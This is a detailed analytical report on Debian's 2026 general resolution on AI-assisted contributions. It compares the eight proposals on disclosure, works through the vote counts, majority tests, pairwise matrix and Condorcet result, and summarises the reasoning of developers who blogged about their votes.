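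Readers' preferences also matter in emails and bug discussions. *debian project 202504 summary* records that Russ Allbery finds LLM prose "soulless" and would rather struggle with a real person's imperfect English. Someone who feels this way would want to see a label before spending time on a reply. Stefano Zacchiroli's suggestion to follow the practice of scientific journals would also have required disclosure.

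A common objection is that nobody could check whether code was generated. One Slashdot reader asked how GCC's developers would recognise generated code after a contributor had removed the excessive comments. Any duty to disclose would have the same problem and would favour people who stayed silent, as Jackson's rule would have done. Another reader thought the voluntary rule would instead encourage people to exploit it.

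Journals cannot detect every undisclosed use of AI either, but they can still ask authors to be honest. A compulsory disclosure rule might work similarly among developers who know and trust each other. Like a ban, it would have less effect on strangers who have never read Debian's rules.

Another difficulty is deciding which uses of AI people must disclose, since the same tool can correct spelling, suggest a variable name or write a complete program. Requiring disclosure of every use would produce many uninformative labels. Nussbaum proposed requiring it only for significant uses, but people would then have to judge what is significant, and a mistake could look like dishonesty. Bécue's allowance for tab-completion only partly solved this problem.

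Labels also become less informative as more people use AI. When nearly every change has a label, as at the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers can hardly give each labelled change special attention. A label that distinguished a lightly edited draft from a fully generated patch would be more useful, but it would require more work and finer judgments from contributors.

This objection weakens the argument about reviewers more than the argument about records. Even if most commits involved AI, a search for one model's work would still be useful as long as people named the model, which none of the three proposals required. Nussbaum came closest by asking contributors to disclose the use of "the tool". A developer could have followed Bécue's clause by writing only "AI-assisted".

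Haber's approach relies on the principle that a contribution has to meet the same standards whoever or whatever wrote it. This is a good reason not to reject a patch merely because it has a label, but a weaker reason to make labels optional. Debian already keeps records that have nothing to do with quality, such as each package's changelog and copyright file.

### The four test contributions

In case (a), a model explains why a package does not build and the developer writes the fix. All three proposals allow this. Under option 2, it is unclear whether the developer should disclose using the model, because an explanation that identifies the cause might count as substantial assistance. Under option 4, the developer should probably mark the fix, because Bécue's clause covers any AI-assisted work. Haber's proposal would encourage the developer to mention the model.

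The options differ most clearly in case (b), where a developer reviews, tests and uploads a patch without mentioning the model. Under option 5, she has done everything expected of her on quality and breaks no rule by not mentioning the model. Under options 2 and 4, she should have disclosed it because it wrote the whole patch. Whether the omission would have made the upload unacceptable depends on how strictly one reads "should" in those options.

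The bug report in case (c) is also acceptable under all three proposals. Nussbaum's disclosure clause explicitly covers bug discussions, so the developer should say that a model wrote the report. Bécue's clause doesn't mention them, but it probably applies because they are work for Debian. If the notes describe a security bug that is not yet public, she must also be careful about which model she gives them to. A model on her own computer would be suitable under all three.

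The agent in case (d) files bugs against 300 packages. Options 2 and 5 ask its user to discuss the plan first and oversee the agent, and option 5 also asks the user to seek consensus. Option 4 has no rule about bulk changes, but the user would have to understand and be able to defend all 300 reports, which would probably take days.

| Proposal | (a) Explained build failure | (b) Undisclosed patch | (c) Drafted bug report | (d) Mass filing |
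|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, Social Contract ban | Probably forbids it | Forbids it | Unclear | Unclear, but forbids any attached patches |
| Option 2, allow with conditions | Allows it, perhaps with disclosure | Allows AI-written patches, but contributors should disclose | Allows it, but contributors should disclose | Contributors should discuss it first, oversee the agent and disclose |
| Option 3, reject as far as practical | Allows it with disclosure | Breaks the disclosure rule | Breaks the rule on messages | Breaks the rule on messages |
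| Option 4, accept for Debian work | Allows it, probably with a mark | Allows AI-written patches, but contributors should mark them | Allows it, probably with a mark | Allows it if the submitter understands and can defend every report; should be marked |
| Option 5, responsible use | Allows it | Allows it, but encourages disclosure | Allows it, but encourages disclosure | Contributors should seek consensus first and oversee the agent |
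| Option 6, cautious approach | Allows it, but encourages avoidance | Allows it, but encourages avoidance and disclosure | Allows it, but maintainers may refuse it | Allows it, but maintainers may refuse the reports |
| Option 7, created by humans | Allows it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| Option 8, climate statement | Allows it, but encourages avoidance | Allows it, but encourages avoidance and would appreciate disclosure | Allows it, but encourages avoidance | Allows it, but encourages avoidance |

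## How the votes were counted

Voting closed at the end of 28 August 2026, and Debian's counting program started about three minutes later. Option 5, Marc Haber's neutral statement, beat every other option head to head, so the count did not require the rules for breaking cycles or a casting vote from the Project Leader, Sruthi Chandran.

### Emails, ballots and voters

Of Debian's 1,045 developers, 425 voted, a turnout of 41%. A table of leader elections (Debian, 2026) shows a higher turnout in only one of the fourteen held from 2013 to 2026, at 45% in 2021. Turnout in the April 2026 election, which had only one candidate, was 33%.

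The number of emails was much larger than the number of voters. Debian published these statistics for the ballot:

| Stage | Number remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emails received | 575 | |
| Emails the program could decode | 569 | 6 |
| Emails with a valid signature | 499 | 70 |
| Ballots accepted | 438 | 61 |
| Individual voters | 425 | 13 repeat ballots |

Debian rejected 137 emails, including 61 malformed ballots. Most of the malformed ballots contained an invisible character, usually one that looks like a space, which kept the counting program from reading the rankings correctly. Ballots signed with an expired key still counted, although Debian usually could not send those voters an encrypted acknowledgement.

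The 137 rejected emails made up 24% of the total, a larger share than in any leader election since 2007. Debian sent a notice for each rejection, and the sender could correct the mistake and try again while voting was open, so fewer than 137 people may have lost their votes. The statistics do not show how many succeeded on a later attempt. A stray character is unlikely to have affected the supporters of one proposal more than those of another.

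The 438 accepted ballots came from 425 people because some developers voted more than once, and Debian counted one ballot per person. Using 575 as the number of voters would put turnout at 55%, which is far too high. Techzine's *Debian project will not ban the use of AI*, citing The Register, reported that "nearly 450" votes were valid, which loosely describes the 438 accepted ballots rather than the 425 that decided the result.

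### Quorum and majority

All eight proposals passed the quorum of 48.49 votes over "None of the above" (NOTA). Even option 1, the Social Contract ban, had 144 such votes.

The majority test, which compares the votes above and below NOTA, was harder:

| Option | Above NOTA | Below NOTA | Ratio | Ratio needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Social Contract ban | 144 | 257 | 0.56 | at least 3 | Dropped |
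| 2, allow with conditions | 267 | 139 | 1.92 | more than 1 | Passed |
| 3, reject as far as practical | 176 | 230 | 0.77 | more than 1 | Dropped |
| 4, accept for Debian work | 259 | 146 | 1.77 | more than 1 | Passed |
| 5, responsible use | 281 | 126 | 2.23 | more than 1 | Passed |
| 6, cautious approach | 276 | 133 | 2.08 | more than 1 | Passed |
| 7, created by humans | 213 | 192 | 1.11 | more than 1 | Passed |
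| 8, climate statement | 225 | 176 | 1.28 | more than 1 | Passed |

Option 1, the Social Contract ban, would have failed even under a simple majority rule. Of the 401 voters who expressed a preference between it and NOTA, 144 preferred the ban, and the 3:1 rule required 301. Linuxiac's *Debian Says Yes to Generative AI, but Keeps Humans Accountable* (2026) correctly reported that the ban "did not reach the required majority", but readers could take this to mean that the 3:1 rule had blocked a ban most voters wanted.

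Ian Jackson's option 3 came closer, and would have beaten NOTA if 28 of the 230 voters who ranked it below NOTA had ranked it above. Gard Spreemann's option 7, which would have banned AI output, beat NOTA by only 21 votes and would have been eliminated if 11 voters had switched sides.

None of the eight proposals reached a 3:1 majority. Haber's came closest, with 281 votes to 126, but as an amendment to the Social Contract it would have needed 306 of those 407 voters.

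If option 7 had been the only proposal and voters had ranked it against NOTA in the same way, Debian would have banned AI output from direct contributions by 213 votes to 192. Some people might have voted differently on such a ballot, since a voter who expects a better proposal to win has less reason to think hard about whether to rank option 7 above or below NOTA. On the actual ballot, the ban failed because voters preferred other proposals to it, not because most of them found it unacceptable.

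### The pairwise matrix

Debian published the comparisons between all nine options in a table called a pairwise matrix. Each cell shows how many voters ranked the row's option above the column's option.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | NOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 111 | 88 | 118 | 115 | 108 | 95 | 92 | 144 |
| **2** | 273 | – | 257 | 181 | 148 | 178 | 238 | 229 | 267 |
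| **3** | 213 | 125 | – | 133 | 127 | 118 | 132 | 124 | 176 |
| **4** | 274 | 136 | 259 | – | 115 | 164 | 238 | 228 | 259 |
| **5** | 287 | 203 | 272 | 232 | – | 210 | 251 | 244 | 281 |
| **6** | 277 | 173 | 260 | 189 | 130 | – | 236 | 225 | 276 |
| **7** | 230 | 149 | 193 | 150 | 139 | 133 | – | 148 | 213 |
| **8** | 232 | 162 | 203 | 164 | 154 | 155 | 179 | – | 225 |
| **NOTA** | 257 | 139 | 230 | 146 | 126 | 133 | 192 | 176 | – |

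The result of each contest between two options is recorded in two cells. Row 5, column 2 shows that 203 voters ranked option 5 above option 2, and row 2, column 5 shows that 148 ranked option 2 above option 5, so option 5 won that contest by 203 to 148. The nine options produce 36 contests, which account for the 72 filled cells.

Every number in row 5 is larger than the matching number in column 5. Against the options that had passed the majority test, Haber's proposal won by these votes:

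- 203–148 against option 2, allow with conditions
- 210–130 against option 6, cautious approach
- 232–115 against option 4, accept for Debian work
- 244–154 against option 8, climate statement
- 251–139 against option 7, created by humans

The winning option also beat "None of the above" and the two proposals that Debian had already dropped. This made it the Condorcet winner and the only member of the Schwartz set.

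### The complete order

Debian's procedure produces a winner, not a second or third place. The matrix nevertheless puts all nine options in a complete order:

| Place | Option | Contests won | Result against the next option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, responsible use | 8 | 203–148 |
| 2 | 2, allow with conditions | 7 | 178–173 |
| 3 | 6, cautious approach | 6 | 189–164 |
| 4 | 4, accept for Debian work | 5 | 228–164 |
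| 5 | 8, climate statement | 4 | 179–148 |
| 6 | 7, created by humans | 3 | 213–192 |
| 7 | NOTA | 2 | 230–176 |
| 8 | 3, reject as far as practical | 1 | 213–88 |
| 9 | 1, Social Contract ban | 0 | |

The third column shows that the order contains no cycle of defeats. Option 5 won all eight of its contests, so it cannot be part of a cycle. Option 2 won seven and lost only to option 5, so it beat every option below it. Option 6 won six and lost only to options 5 and 2. The same reasoning applies down to option 1, which lost to every other option.

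Debian also published a diagram of the result. It shows the two dropped proposals as pink octagons, with arrows leading to them from NOTA. A dotted arrow from option 3 to option 1 marks a gap of 125 votes, the largest between adjacent options in the order.

If some options had been left off the ballot and voters had ranked the rest in the same way, the highest remaining option in the order would have won. Without Haber's proposal, that would have been Lucas Nussbaum's option 2, and with neither of those on the ballot, Tobias Frost's option 6. Removing any or all of options 1, 3, 4, 7 and 8 would not have changed the winner.

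### How firm the result was

The closest contest on the ballot was between options 2 and 6. Nussbaum's proposal won it by five votes. Three voters could have reversed that result by changing sides, but this would only have swapped second and third place.

Option 5's narrowest win was over option 2, by 55 votes. If 28 voters who ranked option 5 directly above option 2 had swapped the two, option 2 would have won that contest by 176 to 175. Option 2 beat every other option, so Debian would then have adopted Nussbaum's conditions.

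A victory for option 6 would have taken a different route, because option 6 also lost to option 2. Suppose 41 voters who had ranked option 5 directly above option 6 had swapped those two. The three leading proposals would then have formed a cycle:

- Option 6 beats option 5 by 171–169.
- Option 5 beats option 2 by 203–148.
- Option 2 beats option 6 by 178–173.

Option 6's win over option 5, with 171 votes, is the weakest of the three defeats, so Debian would have dropped it. Option 5 would still have won, even though more voters preferred option 6.

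Frost's proposal, option 6, needed 48 swaps to win. It would then have beaten option 5 by 178 votes to 162, while option 2 beat option 6 by 178 to 173. When two wins have the same number of votes on the winning side, Debian treats the one with more votes on the losing side as weaker. Debian would therefore have set aside option 2's win, and option 6 would have won.

Each proposal would have needed at least this many swaps to win by reversing its contest with option 5. The two numbers are 7% and 11% of the people who voted, so the result did not depend on a few ballots.

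### Why the pairs do not add up to 425

Option 5 beat option 2 by 203 votes to 148. The other 74 voters ranked the two equally or left both blank. The ballot generator on Nussbaum's comparison page, *Debian General Resolution 2026/002*, could not produce ties, so voters who wanted to rank options equally had to edit the ballot text by hand.

Debian's *Tally Sheet for the votes cast* from an older vote, on the resolution process, shows how such ballots are recorded, with one digit for each of the three options. A voter recorded as "213" ranked the middle option first, the first option second and the last option third. One recorded as "112" ranked the first two options equally, above the third. One recorded as "-1-" ranked only the middle option. That ballot counts for the middle option against each of the others but doesn't affect the comparison between those two.

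In 2026 ties were most common between proposals with something in common. The number of voters without a preference was:

- 124 between options 1 and 3, which both failed the majority test
- 108 between options 2 and 4, which both allowed AI-assisted work
- 85 between options 5 and 6
- 74 between options 2 and 6
- 23 between options 1 and 5
- 16 between option 6 and NOTA

A voter with no recorded preference between options 1 and 3 may have liked both equally, disliked both equally or left both blank, and the matrix is the same in each case. For each proposal, only 16 to 24 voters had no preference between it and NOTA, so nearly everyone indicated whether they would accept it, even if they didn't rank it carefully against the others.

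Ties also let option 5 win two of its contests without the support of half the voters. Of the 425 people who voted, 48% ranked it above option 2 and 49% ranked it above option 6. In each contest, fewer voters ranked the other option higher.

### No single percentage "in favour"

In a vote between yes and no, the share of yes votes describes the result. The 2026 vote has no equivalent figure, because the share of voters "in favour" of option 5 depends on the alternative:

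| Option 5 against | Prefer option 5 | Prefer the other | No preference | Option 5's share of those with a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2 | 203 | 148 | 74 | 58% |
| Option 8 | 244 | 154 | 27 | 61% |
| Option 6 | 210 | 130 | 85 | 62% |
| Option 7 | 251 | 139 | 35 | 64% |
| Option 4 | 232 | 115 | 78 | 67% |
| Option 3 | 272 | 127 | 26 | 68% |
| NOTA | 281 | 126 | 18 | 69% |
| Option 1 | 287 | 115 | 23 | 71% |

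Each percentage is lower if people without a preference are included. The 281 developers who ranked option 5 above NOTA were 69% of those with a preference, 66% of those who voted and 27% of all Debian developers.

The same ballot can also count for the winner in one comparison and against it in another. Suppose a developer ranked options 2 and 4 equal first, options 6 and 8 equal next, then option 5 (the winner), then NOTA, with options 1, 3 and 7 below it. She would be one of the 148 voters who preferred option 2 to option 5, one of the 154 who preferred option 8 to option 5, and one of the 281 who preferred option 5 to NOTA. Her ballot would not count in the comparison between options 2 and 4 because she ranked them equally.

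The 425 voters ranked an average of 4.3 of the eight proposals above NOTA, based on the "Above NOTA" column's total of 1,841. Many voters must therefore have accepted several proposals.

Some of those proposals contradicted each other. Option 5, which allows AI-written patches, was preferred to NOTA by 281 voters, and option 7, which forbids them, by 213. These add up to 494, but only 425 people voted, so at least 69 must have ranked both options above NOTA. Among voters with a preference between each option and NOTA, 69% accepted option 5 and 53% accepted option 7, but the two groups overlap.

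Ludditus' *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026) quotes Nussbaum describing the community as split 64% to 36% between the winner and the most popular ban, and 61% to 39% between the winner and the most popular proposal to "discourage" AI use. The first split matches option 5's win over option 7, and the second matches its win over option 8. Both leave out voters who had no preference between the two options compared.

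His choice of option 8 for the second comparison is questionable, because Frost's option 6 also encouraged people to avoid generative AI and beat option 8 by 225 to 155. Using option 6 instead barely changes the result, which becomes 62% to 38%. The word "split" is a larger problem, because someone who ranked option 5 above option 7 could still have ranked both below NOTA. The 64% therefore includes people who did not want the winning proposal.

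### What only the individual ballots can show

The matrix records how many voters ranked one option above another, but not where the two options stood on each ballot, so it doesn't show first preferences. Two groups of voters can produce the same matrix with different first choices. Suppose one voter ranks three options X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X. All three pairwise contests end 1–1, and the first choices are X and Z. If the voters instead rank the options Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y, all three contests still end 1–1, but the first choices are Y and Z.

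The matrix does set upper limits. Anyone who put option 5 alone in first place must also have ranked it above option 2, and only 203 people did so. Fewer than half of the voters can therefore have had option 5 as their sole first choice. The same reasoning, using the smallest number in each row, gives these limits for the other proposals:

| Option | Most voters who can have ranked it alone in first place |
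|---|---|
| 5, responsible use | 203 |
| 8, climate statement | 154 |
| 2, allow with conditions | 148 |
| 7, created by humans | 133 |
| 6, cautious approach | 130 |
| 3, reject as far as practical | 118 |
| 4, accept for Debian work | 115 |
| 1, Social Contract ban | 88 |

These figures are upper limits. They add up to far more than 425, so most of the true figures must be well below them. Techzine wrote that option 5 "received the most support", which is true of its head-to-head contests and of the number of voters who ranked it above NOTA. The matrix doesn't show whether it also had the most first preferences.

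Debian's tally sheet lists each anonymous ranking separately, so it would show which complete rankings were common, how many voters left options blank, and how many of Nussbaum's supporters ranked Haber's proposal next.

Individual rankings also make it possible to test other voting methods. Electorama's *Debian 2021 General Resolution 001* calculated the winner of the vote about Richard Stallman under several systems. One was instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first preferences and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot. Under that method, a proposal that many people rank second can be eliminated early, even if it would beat every rival head to head. Option 5 may have had enough first preferences to avoid this in 2026, but the pairwise totals don't show whether it did.

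## Why voluntary disclosure won

Marc Haber's proposal, Option 5, lets contributors decide whether to disclose their use of AI, and it beat every other option. Voters may have preferred it for reasons other than its disclosure clause, because they ranked whole proposals and Option 5 also differed from its rivals in its stance on AI and in how many rules it added. The pairwise results rule out only some of the possible explanations for its win.

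### The ban and the 3:1 rule

According to Debian's figures, the ban in option 1 lost to NOTA by 144 votes to 257. It would have failed even if amending the Social Contract had required only a simple majority instead of 3:1.

Option 1 would have lost even if Debian had skipped the majority test. It lost to all seven other proposals, including option 5 by 115 to 287. In each matchup, between 28% and 30% of voters with a preference favored option 1, whether the alternative was Haber's neutral statement or Ian Jackson's attempt to discourage LLMs through the Code of Conduct.

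At most 88 of the 425 voters (21%) ranked this ban, option 1, alone in first place, because only 88 ranked it above option 3. The true number is probably lower, since those 88 would also include any strong supporters of AI who ranked option 1 second to last and option 3 last.

Some voters may have ranked option 1 joint first with another proposal, such as option 3. According to the matrix, 287 voters ranked option 5 above option 1, which leaves at most 138 who could have put option 1 first, alone or tied.

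The 3:1 rule could still have hurt the ban indirectly. Some developers may have disliked putting a rule about a new technology into the Social Contract, which is so hard to change, but might have accepted the same rule as a position statement. Gard Spreemann's option 7 partly tests this because it banned AI output without changing the Social Contract. It had 213 votes over NOTA, 69 more than option 1. But option 7 also let contributors use AI for research and analysis, which may account for some of the 69 extra votes.

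### The ban that most voters accepted

Option 7, which would have banned AI output, beat "None of the above" by 213 votes to 192, so more voters found the ban acceptable than unacceptable. It lost to all five other proposals that passed the majority test, each of which allowed contributors to submit AI output.

About a third of the voters preferred option 7, a ban, to any given permissive proposal. The count ranged from 133 against Tobias Frost's option 6 to 150 against Pierre-Elliott Bécue's option 4. The ban's majority over NOTA also depended on voters who found it acceptable but did not prefer it to the permissive proposals.

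While 213 voters ranked option 7, the ban, above NOTA, only 139 ranked it above option 5, Haber's proposal. That second group, who accepted the ban but liked Haber's proposal at least as much, therefore had at least 74 members. To beat option 5 head to head, option 7 would have needed 57 of the 251 voters who preferred option 5 to reverse their order.

The closest of the five contests was between Spreemann's proposal and Holger Levsen's climate statement, option 8. Levsen's won by 179 to 148, with 98 voters expressing no preference. Levsen condemned LLM use in the strongest terms of any proposal that passed the majority test, but only asked people to avoid it. Spreemann wrote calmly about trust and extra work, but forbade AI output.

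Opponents of the ban had several reasons. In *Optimistic take on AI*, a blog post from the second week of voting, Mahinovs (2026) called option 7 self-contradictory because it did not apply to upstream code. A developer could generate an entire program with AI outside Debian and package it for Debian the next day, as long as the packaging was human work. He made the same complaint about option 1, and argued that if the copyright status of AI output really was unclear, Debian would have to go back to pre-AI versions of the Linux kernel to be consistent.

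Supporters of option 7 had an answer to Mahinovs' objection. Spreemann was concerned about the extra work that AI users leave to their colleagues in Debian, and he could address that without solving every problem with upstream code. The objection is more damaging to Geiger's copyright argument for option 1, which, unlike Spreemann's, depends on AI output being unfit to distribute.

### Was it the disclosure clause?

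The five permissive proposals that passed the majority test fall into two groups on disclosure. Options 5, 6 and 8 left it voluntary, while options 2 and 4 said that contributors "should" disclose or mark AI-assisted work. If disclosure had decided the vote, the three voluntary proposals ought to have beaten the other two. There were six contests between the groups:

| | Against option 2 | Against option 4 |
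|---|---|---|
| Option 5, responsible use | Won 203–148 | Won 232–115 |
| Option 6, cautious approach | Lost 173–178 | Won 189–164 |
| Option 8, climate statement | Lost 162–229 | Lost 164–228 |

The voluntary and expected disclosure options each won three of the six head-to-head contests between the two groups. The final order of the five options was 5, 2, 6, 4, 8, alternating between voluntary and expected disclosure.

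The matrix also puts an upper limit on how many people voted on this issue alone. Voters who cared only about keeping disclosure voluntary would have ranked options 5, 6 and 8 above both options 2 and 4. At most 162 voters did so, because only 162 ranked option 8 above option 2, and many of them probably did that because of the climate. Voters who cared only about stronger disclosure would have ranked options 2 and 4 above the other three. At most 115 voters did so, because only 115 ranked option 4 above option 5. At least 148 of the 425 voters therefore ranked the options in neither of these ways.

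Voters preferred option 5 to option 2 by 203 to 148, but that result alone can't establish whether disclosure was the reason. Haber's disclosure clause is one sentence in an eight-paragraph statement, and his text also differs from Lucas Nussbaum's on the harms and benefits of AI, the terms of the tools, testing and the work of autonomous agents. Any of these differences could have influenced some voters on either side.

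Nobody proposed a second version of option 5 that differed only in the sentence on disclosure. With both versions on the ballot, supporters of the shared text could have ranked both high, and the contest between the two versions would have measured opinion on disclosure alone.

Voters also had no clear choice on compulsory disclosure. Option 3 was the only proposal that said contributors "must" disclose, and it lost to all five of these options. But Jackson combined that rule with disciplinary action, a ban on LLM-written messages and a list of accusations that included fraud. No proposal clearly offered mandatory disclosure while otherwise leaving AI users alone. Option 2 came closest, if one reads its conditions strictly.

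### Was it the neutral tone?

Options 5 and 6 are the two most similar proposals on disclosure, because both explicitly say that it is encouraged but not required. Yet option 5 beat option 6 by 210 votes to 130. The most obvious difference is that option 6 also encourages contributors to avoid generative AI where practical. Support among the three voluntary proposals fell as their criticism of AI grew, with option 6 in turn beating option 8, the most critical, by 225 to 155.

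This suggests that Haber's neutrality helped him. Voters did not necessarily dislike every mention of the harm AI does, since option 2 has a longer list of concerns than option 4 and still beat it by 181 to 136. Option 2 also narrowly beat option 6. Voters may have objected more to an official request to stop using AI than to a statement that it causes problems.

Haber's and Frost's proposals, like options 5 and 2, differed in more than one way. Haber's statement is formally neutral, but its claim about productivity makes it slightly favourable to AI, and some voters may have liked it for that. Others may have wanted its more detailed standards on review and large-scale changes. Frost's proposal protected maintainers who refuse AI-assisted work, which Haber's did not mention. Eighty-five voters had no preference between the two.

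Mahinovs objected to Frost's combination of that protection with voluntary disclosure. Suppose a contributor used a model to write a security fix. Under option 6, Debian would have encouraged her to say so, but a maintainer could then have rejected the fix just because she had used a model. If she had said nothing, he would probably have accepted it, and she would have broken no rule. Mahinovs thought this would discourage disclosure and make Debian lose valuable contributions for no good reason.

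A voter who valued disclosure could therefore have preferred option 5 to option 6, even though the two options' clauses are almost the same. But the advantage is small, because Haber did not forbid maintainers to reject AI-assisted patches. A contributor who expects a rejection has much the same reason not to disclose AI use under option 5.

The requirements in Haber's proposal may have mattered as much as its tone. Its attitude toward AI fell between that of Nussbaum's proposal, which allowed AI use outright, and Frost's, which discouraged it. But it mostly restated contributors' existing duties, so its requirements for uploading a patch were close to the permissive end of the ballot. People who disliked both AI and new rules could therefore agree on it with people who used AI every day. The matrix is consistent with such a coalition but doesn't prove that one existed.

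### Was it simply the least objectionable?

Ludditus, a blog that was otherwise scathing about Debian's developers, praised ranked voting for picking the option that voters hate least. Option 5 fits that description, since only 126 voters ranked it below NOTA, the fewest for any proposal.

But option 6 was nearly as acceptable as option 5. 276 voters ranked it above NOTA and 133 below, while 281 ranked option 5 above NOTA. The direct contest between the two was not close, so many voters who could accept both must have preferred Haber's version.

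Debian's method does not look for the least hated option in any case. Options 2 and 6 show the difference:

| | Ranked above NOTA | Ranked below NOTA | Direct contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2, allow with conditions | 267 | 139 | 178 |
| Option 6, cautious approach | 276 | 133 | 173 |

More voters accepted option 6 than option 2, and fewer rejected it, but option 2 won the direct comparison between them. Comparing a proposal with "none of the above" (NOTA) shows only whether each voter found it acceptable. The direct comparison also counts the preferences of voters who accepted both proposals or rejected both.

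### The same ballot without the winner

If Haber had not submitted option 5 and everyone had ranked the remaining options in the same way, Nussbaum's option 2 would have won. Debian would still have allowed AI-assisted work, but contributors would have been expected to disclose significant use. The next winners can be found by removing one winning proposal after another:

| Proposals removed | Winner | Closest contest | AI output | Disclosure |
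|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Option 5 | 203–148 over option 2 | Allowed | Voluntary |
| 5 | Option 2 | 178–173 over option 6 | Allowed with conditions | Expected |
| 5 and 2 | Option 6 | 189–164 over option 4 | Allowed but discouraged | Voluntary |
| 5, 2 and 6 | Option 4 | 228–164 over option 8 | Allowed | Expected |
| 5, 2, 6 and 4 | Option 8 | 179–148 over option 7 | Allowed but discouraged | Voluntary |
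| 5, 2, 6, 4 and 8 | Option 7 | 213–192 over NOTA | Forbidden | Not applicable |

Contributors would have lost the right to submit AI output only if all five permissive proposals had been removed. The disclosure policy would have changed each time one of the first four winners dropped out. Permission to use AI therefore had much firmer support than any particular disclosure rule.

The result in the second row is the least certain. Option 2 beat option 6 by five votes, and 74 voters had no preference between them. If three voters had switched from option 2 to option 6, Debian would have adopted voluntary disclosure along with official advice to avoid AI. Counting only how many voters accepted each proposal would also have put option 6 ahead of option 2, by 276 to 267.

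These calculations assume that nobody would have voted differently. On a ballot without option 5, some of the 74 would have had more reason to compare options 2 and 6 carefully. Haber's supporters might have persuaded colleagues to join them in backing one of the two, or another developer might have written a replacement neutral statement. Such changes could easily have reversed a five-vote result. They would have been much less likely to produce a ban, since option 7 trailed option 2 by 89 votes and option 6 by 103.

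### What voters wrote before the result

The ballot was secret and rankings do not include voters' reasons, but some developers explained their thinking on their own blogs while voting was open or shortly before they voted. Raphaël Hertzog, Wouter Verhelst and Aigars Mahinovs are three of the 425 voters, and they chose to write publicly about a subject on which others stayed silent. None of them favoured a ban, so their posts do not represent the views of the 139 voters who ranked option 7 above option 5.

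Hertzog published his order of preference two days before voting closed:

1. Options 2 and 4
2. Options 6 and 8
3. Option 5
4. NOTA
5. Options 7, 1 and 3

He wanted to make a political statement, but he did not want the vote to divide Debian too deeply, and he worried that a policy Debian might later struggle to defend would discourage newcomers. His political views would have suited a supporter of option 8. He wanted laws that would require AI companies to document their training material, forbid them to scrape the web for it, and give them a way to buy properly sourced data.

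But Hertzog had joined Debian to experiment with interesting technology and make something useful with it, and he found the potential of LLMs "done right" hard to ignore. He decided a clear answer on LLM contributions mattered more than the political statement, so he put options 2 and 4 first.

His ballot helped option 5 against the bans and hurt it against the other four permissive proposals. At most 115 voters can have shared his view that all four were better than Haber's text, because only 115 ranked option 4 above option 5. His reasoning also shows why the 203–148 result is a poor measure of opinion on disclosure. He was one of the 148 who preferred option 2 to option 5, but his stated reason was that Haber did not acknowledge the concerns about AI, and he did not discuss the disclosure clauses.

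In *Programming and GR 2026 002*, Verhelst, who had argued for longer discussion periods in 2021, compared LLMs with earlier programming languages. When COBOL and FORTRAN appeared in the 1950s, some people expected that programmers would no longer be needed, and some later expected the database language SQL to replace database specialists. Both predictions were wrong, because describing a task precisely enough for a computer remained a skilled job. He expected that skill to remain necessary with LLMs. In his own experiments, he had found that they could make a programmer more productive in some niches.

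He nevertheless thought Debian should not encourage LLMs in their current state, because of the scraping, the disregard for licences and the use of energy and cooling water. But he wanted any statement to allow for these problems going away, which counted against option 1 in particular. He did not publish a complete ranking.

Verhelst's wish for a policy that can change may help explain why Options 2 and 5 ranked first and second in the matrix. They are the only proposals in Debian's ballot text with a clause stating that the project's position may evolve without another general resolution. Because both options have this clause, it cannot explain why one beat the other. Verhelst did not mention it, although he credited Haber with recognising that the situation might change.

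Hertzog and Verhelst both disliked the AI industry but hesitated to support a lasting ban. If many other voters felt the same way, that would explain why the bans failed, but not why option 5 succeeded. Hertzog ranked option 5 below four other proposals, and Verhelst described it as a refusal to take a stance.

Mahinovs was much more enthusiastic about AI and came closest to Haber's reasoning. He called option 5 "very well-worded" because it applied the same rules to every contribution and explained why they were enough. He saw no reason to require sustainably generated electricity for work done with AI when Debian does not require it for other work. He would have welcomed a sustainability policy for data centres, but as a separate decision that covered all of Debian's computing.

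He also approved of the disclosure clause in option 2, because others who see a label know to look for the kinds of mistakes AI tends to make. He called that proposal an acceptable starting point and would have liked it to encourage local tools and environmentally responsible services. He spoke more warmly of option 5, mainly because it made no special rules for AI rather than because it kept disclosure voluntary.

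## What the result changed and how people responded

Debian adopted Marc Haber's option 5 as a position statement. It did not change the Social Contract, the Code of Conduct or the software that handles uploads. Contributors may still use AI tools, and must still follow Debian's existing review and licensing rules.

The clearest change is that developers who receive emails telling them to withdraw AI-assisted work can now answer that Debian does not prohibit the tools. Soren Stoutner had described such emails, and Matthias Geiger had argued in option 1 that LLM contributions already conflicted with documents Debian had ratified. The senders can still object to the quality or licensing of the work.

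Debian may also change its position without another general resolution, which the adopted text requires only if the project has to make a decision and cannot reach a consensus. Haber did not explain who would determine whether a consensus existed. Since 139 voters preferred a ban on AI output to his proposal and 148 preferred Lucas Nussbaum's conditions, any important change would probably meet enough opposition to need a vote.

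### One patch from author to archive

Suppose a package stops building after a compiler update. Its maintainer, who has no upload rights, asks a model for a fix and gets a 60-line patch. Debian expects her to understand, review and test the patch, and change it where necessary. She should consider where the code might have come from, and leave it out if she cannot reasonably justify its legal status. Debian encourages her to mention the model, but she writes in the changelog only that she fixed the build.

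She then asks a Debian developer to sponsor the upload. He compares the new package with the previous version, tests it, signs it and uploads it, as he would for any package he sponsors. Haber gave sponsors no extra duties. He warned against "blindly" uploading AI-generated material, but that does not help a sponsor who does not know the patch is AI-generated.

Haber made "the contributor who submits it" responsible for each contribution. In this case the maintainer submitted the patch to her sponsor, who submitted it to Debian. If the patch contains another project's code, each could blame the other. A sensible reading is that she is responsible for the patch and he for deciding to upload it.

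Debian's archive software checks whether the signature belongs to someone entitled to upload the package, but not who or what wrote the code. A team checks the licences of packages new to Debian, but an ordinary update like this one normally skips that step. Later, a security team member may adapt the patch for a stable release, or another distribution may rebuild the package from Debian's source. Pogorelec noted that these people have the same information they had a year earlier, which is the diff showing the changed lines.

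Nobody has to tell any of them that a model was involved, which model it was, or how much of its output the maintainer rewrote. The sponsor can ask her, and though the statement does not oblige her to answer, he does not have to upload her package. According to It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, the Linux kernel has a stricter rule, under which she would have to tag a similar AI-assisted patch.

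### Refusing AI-assisted work

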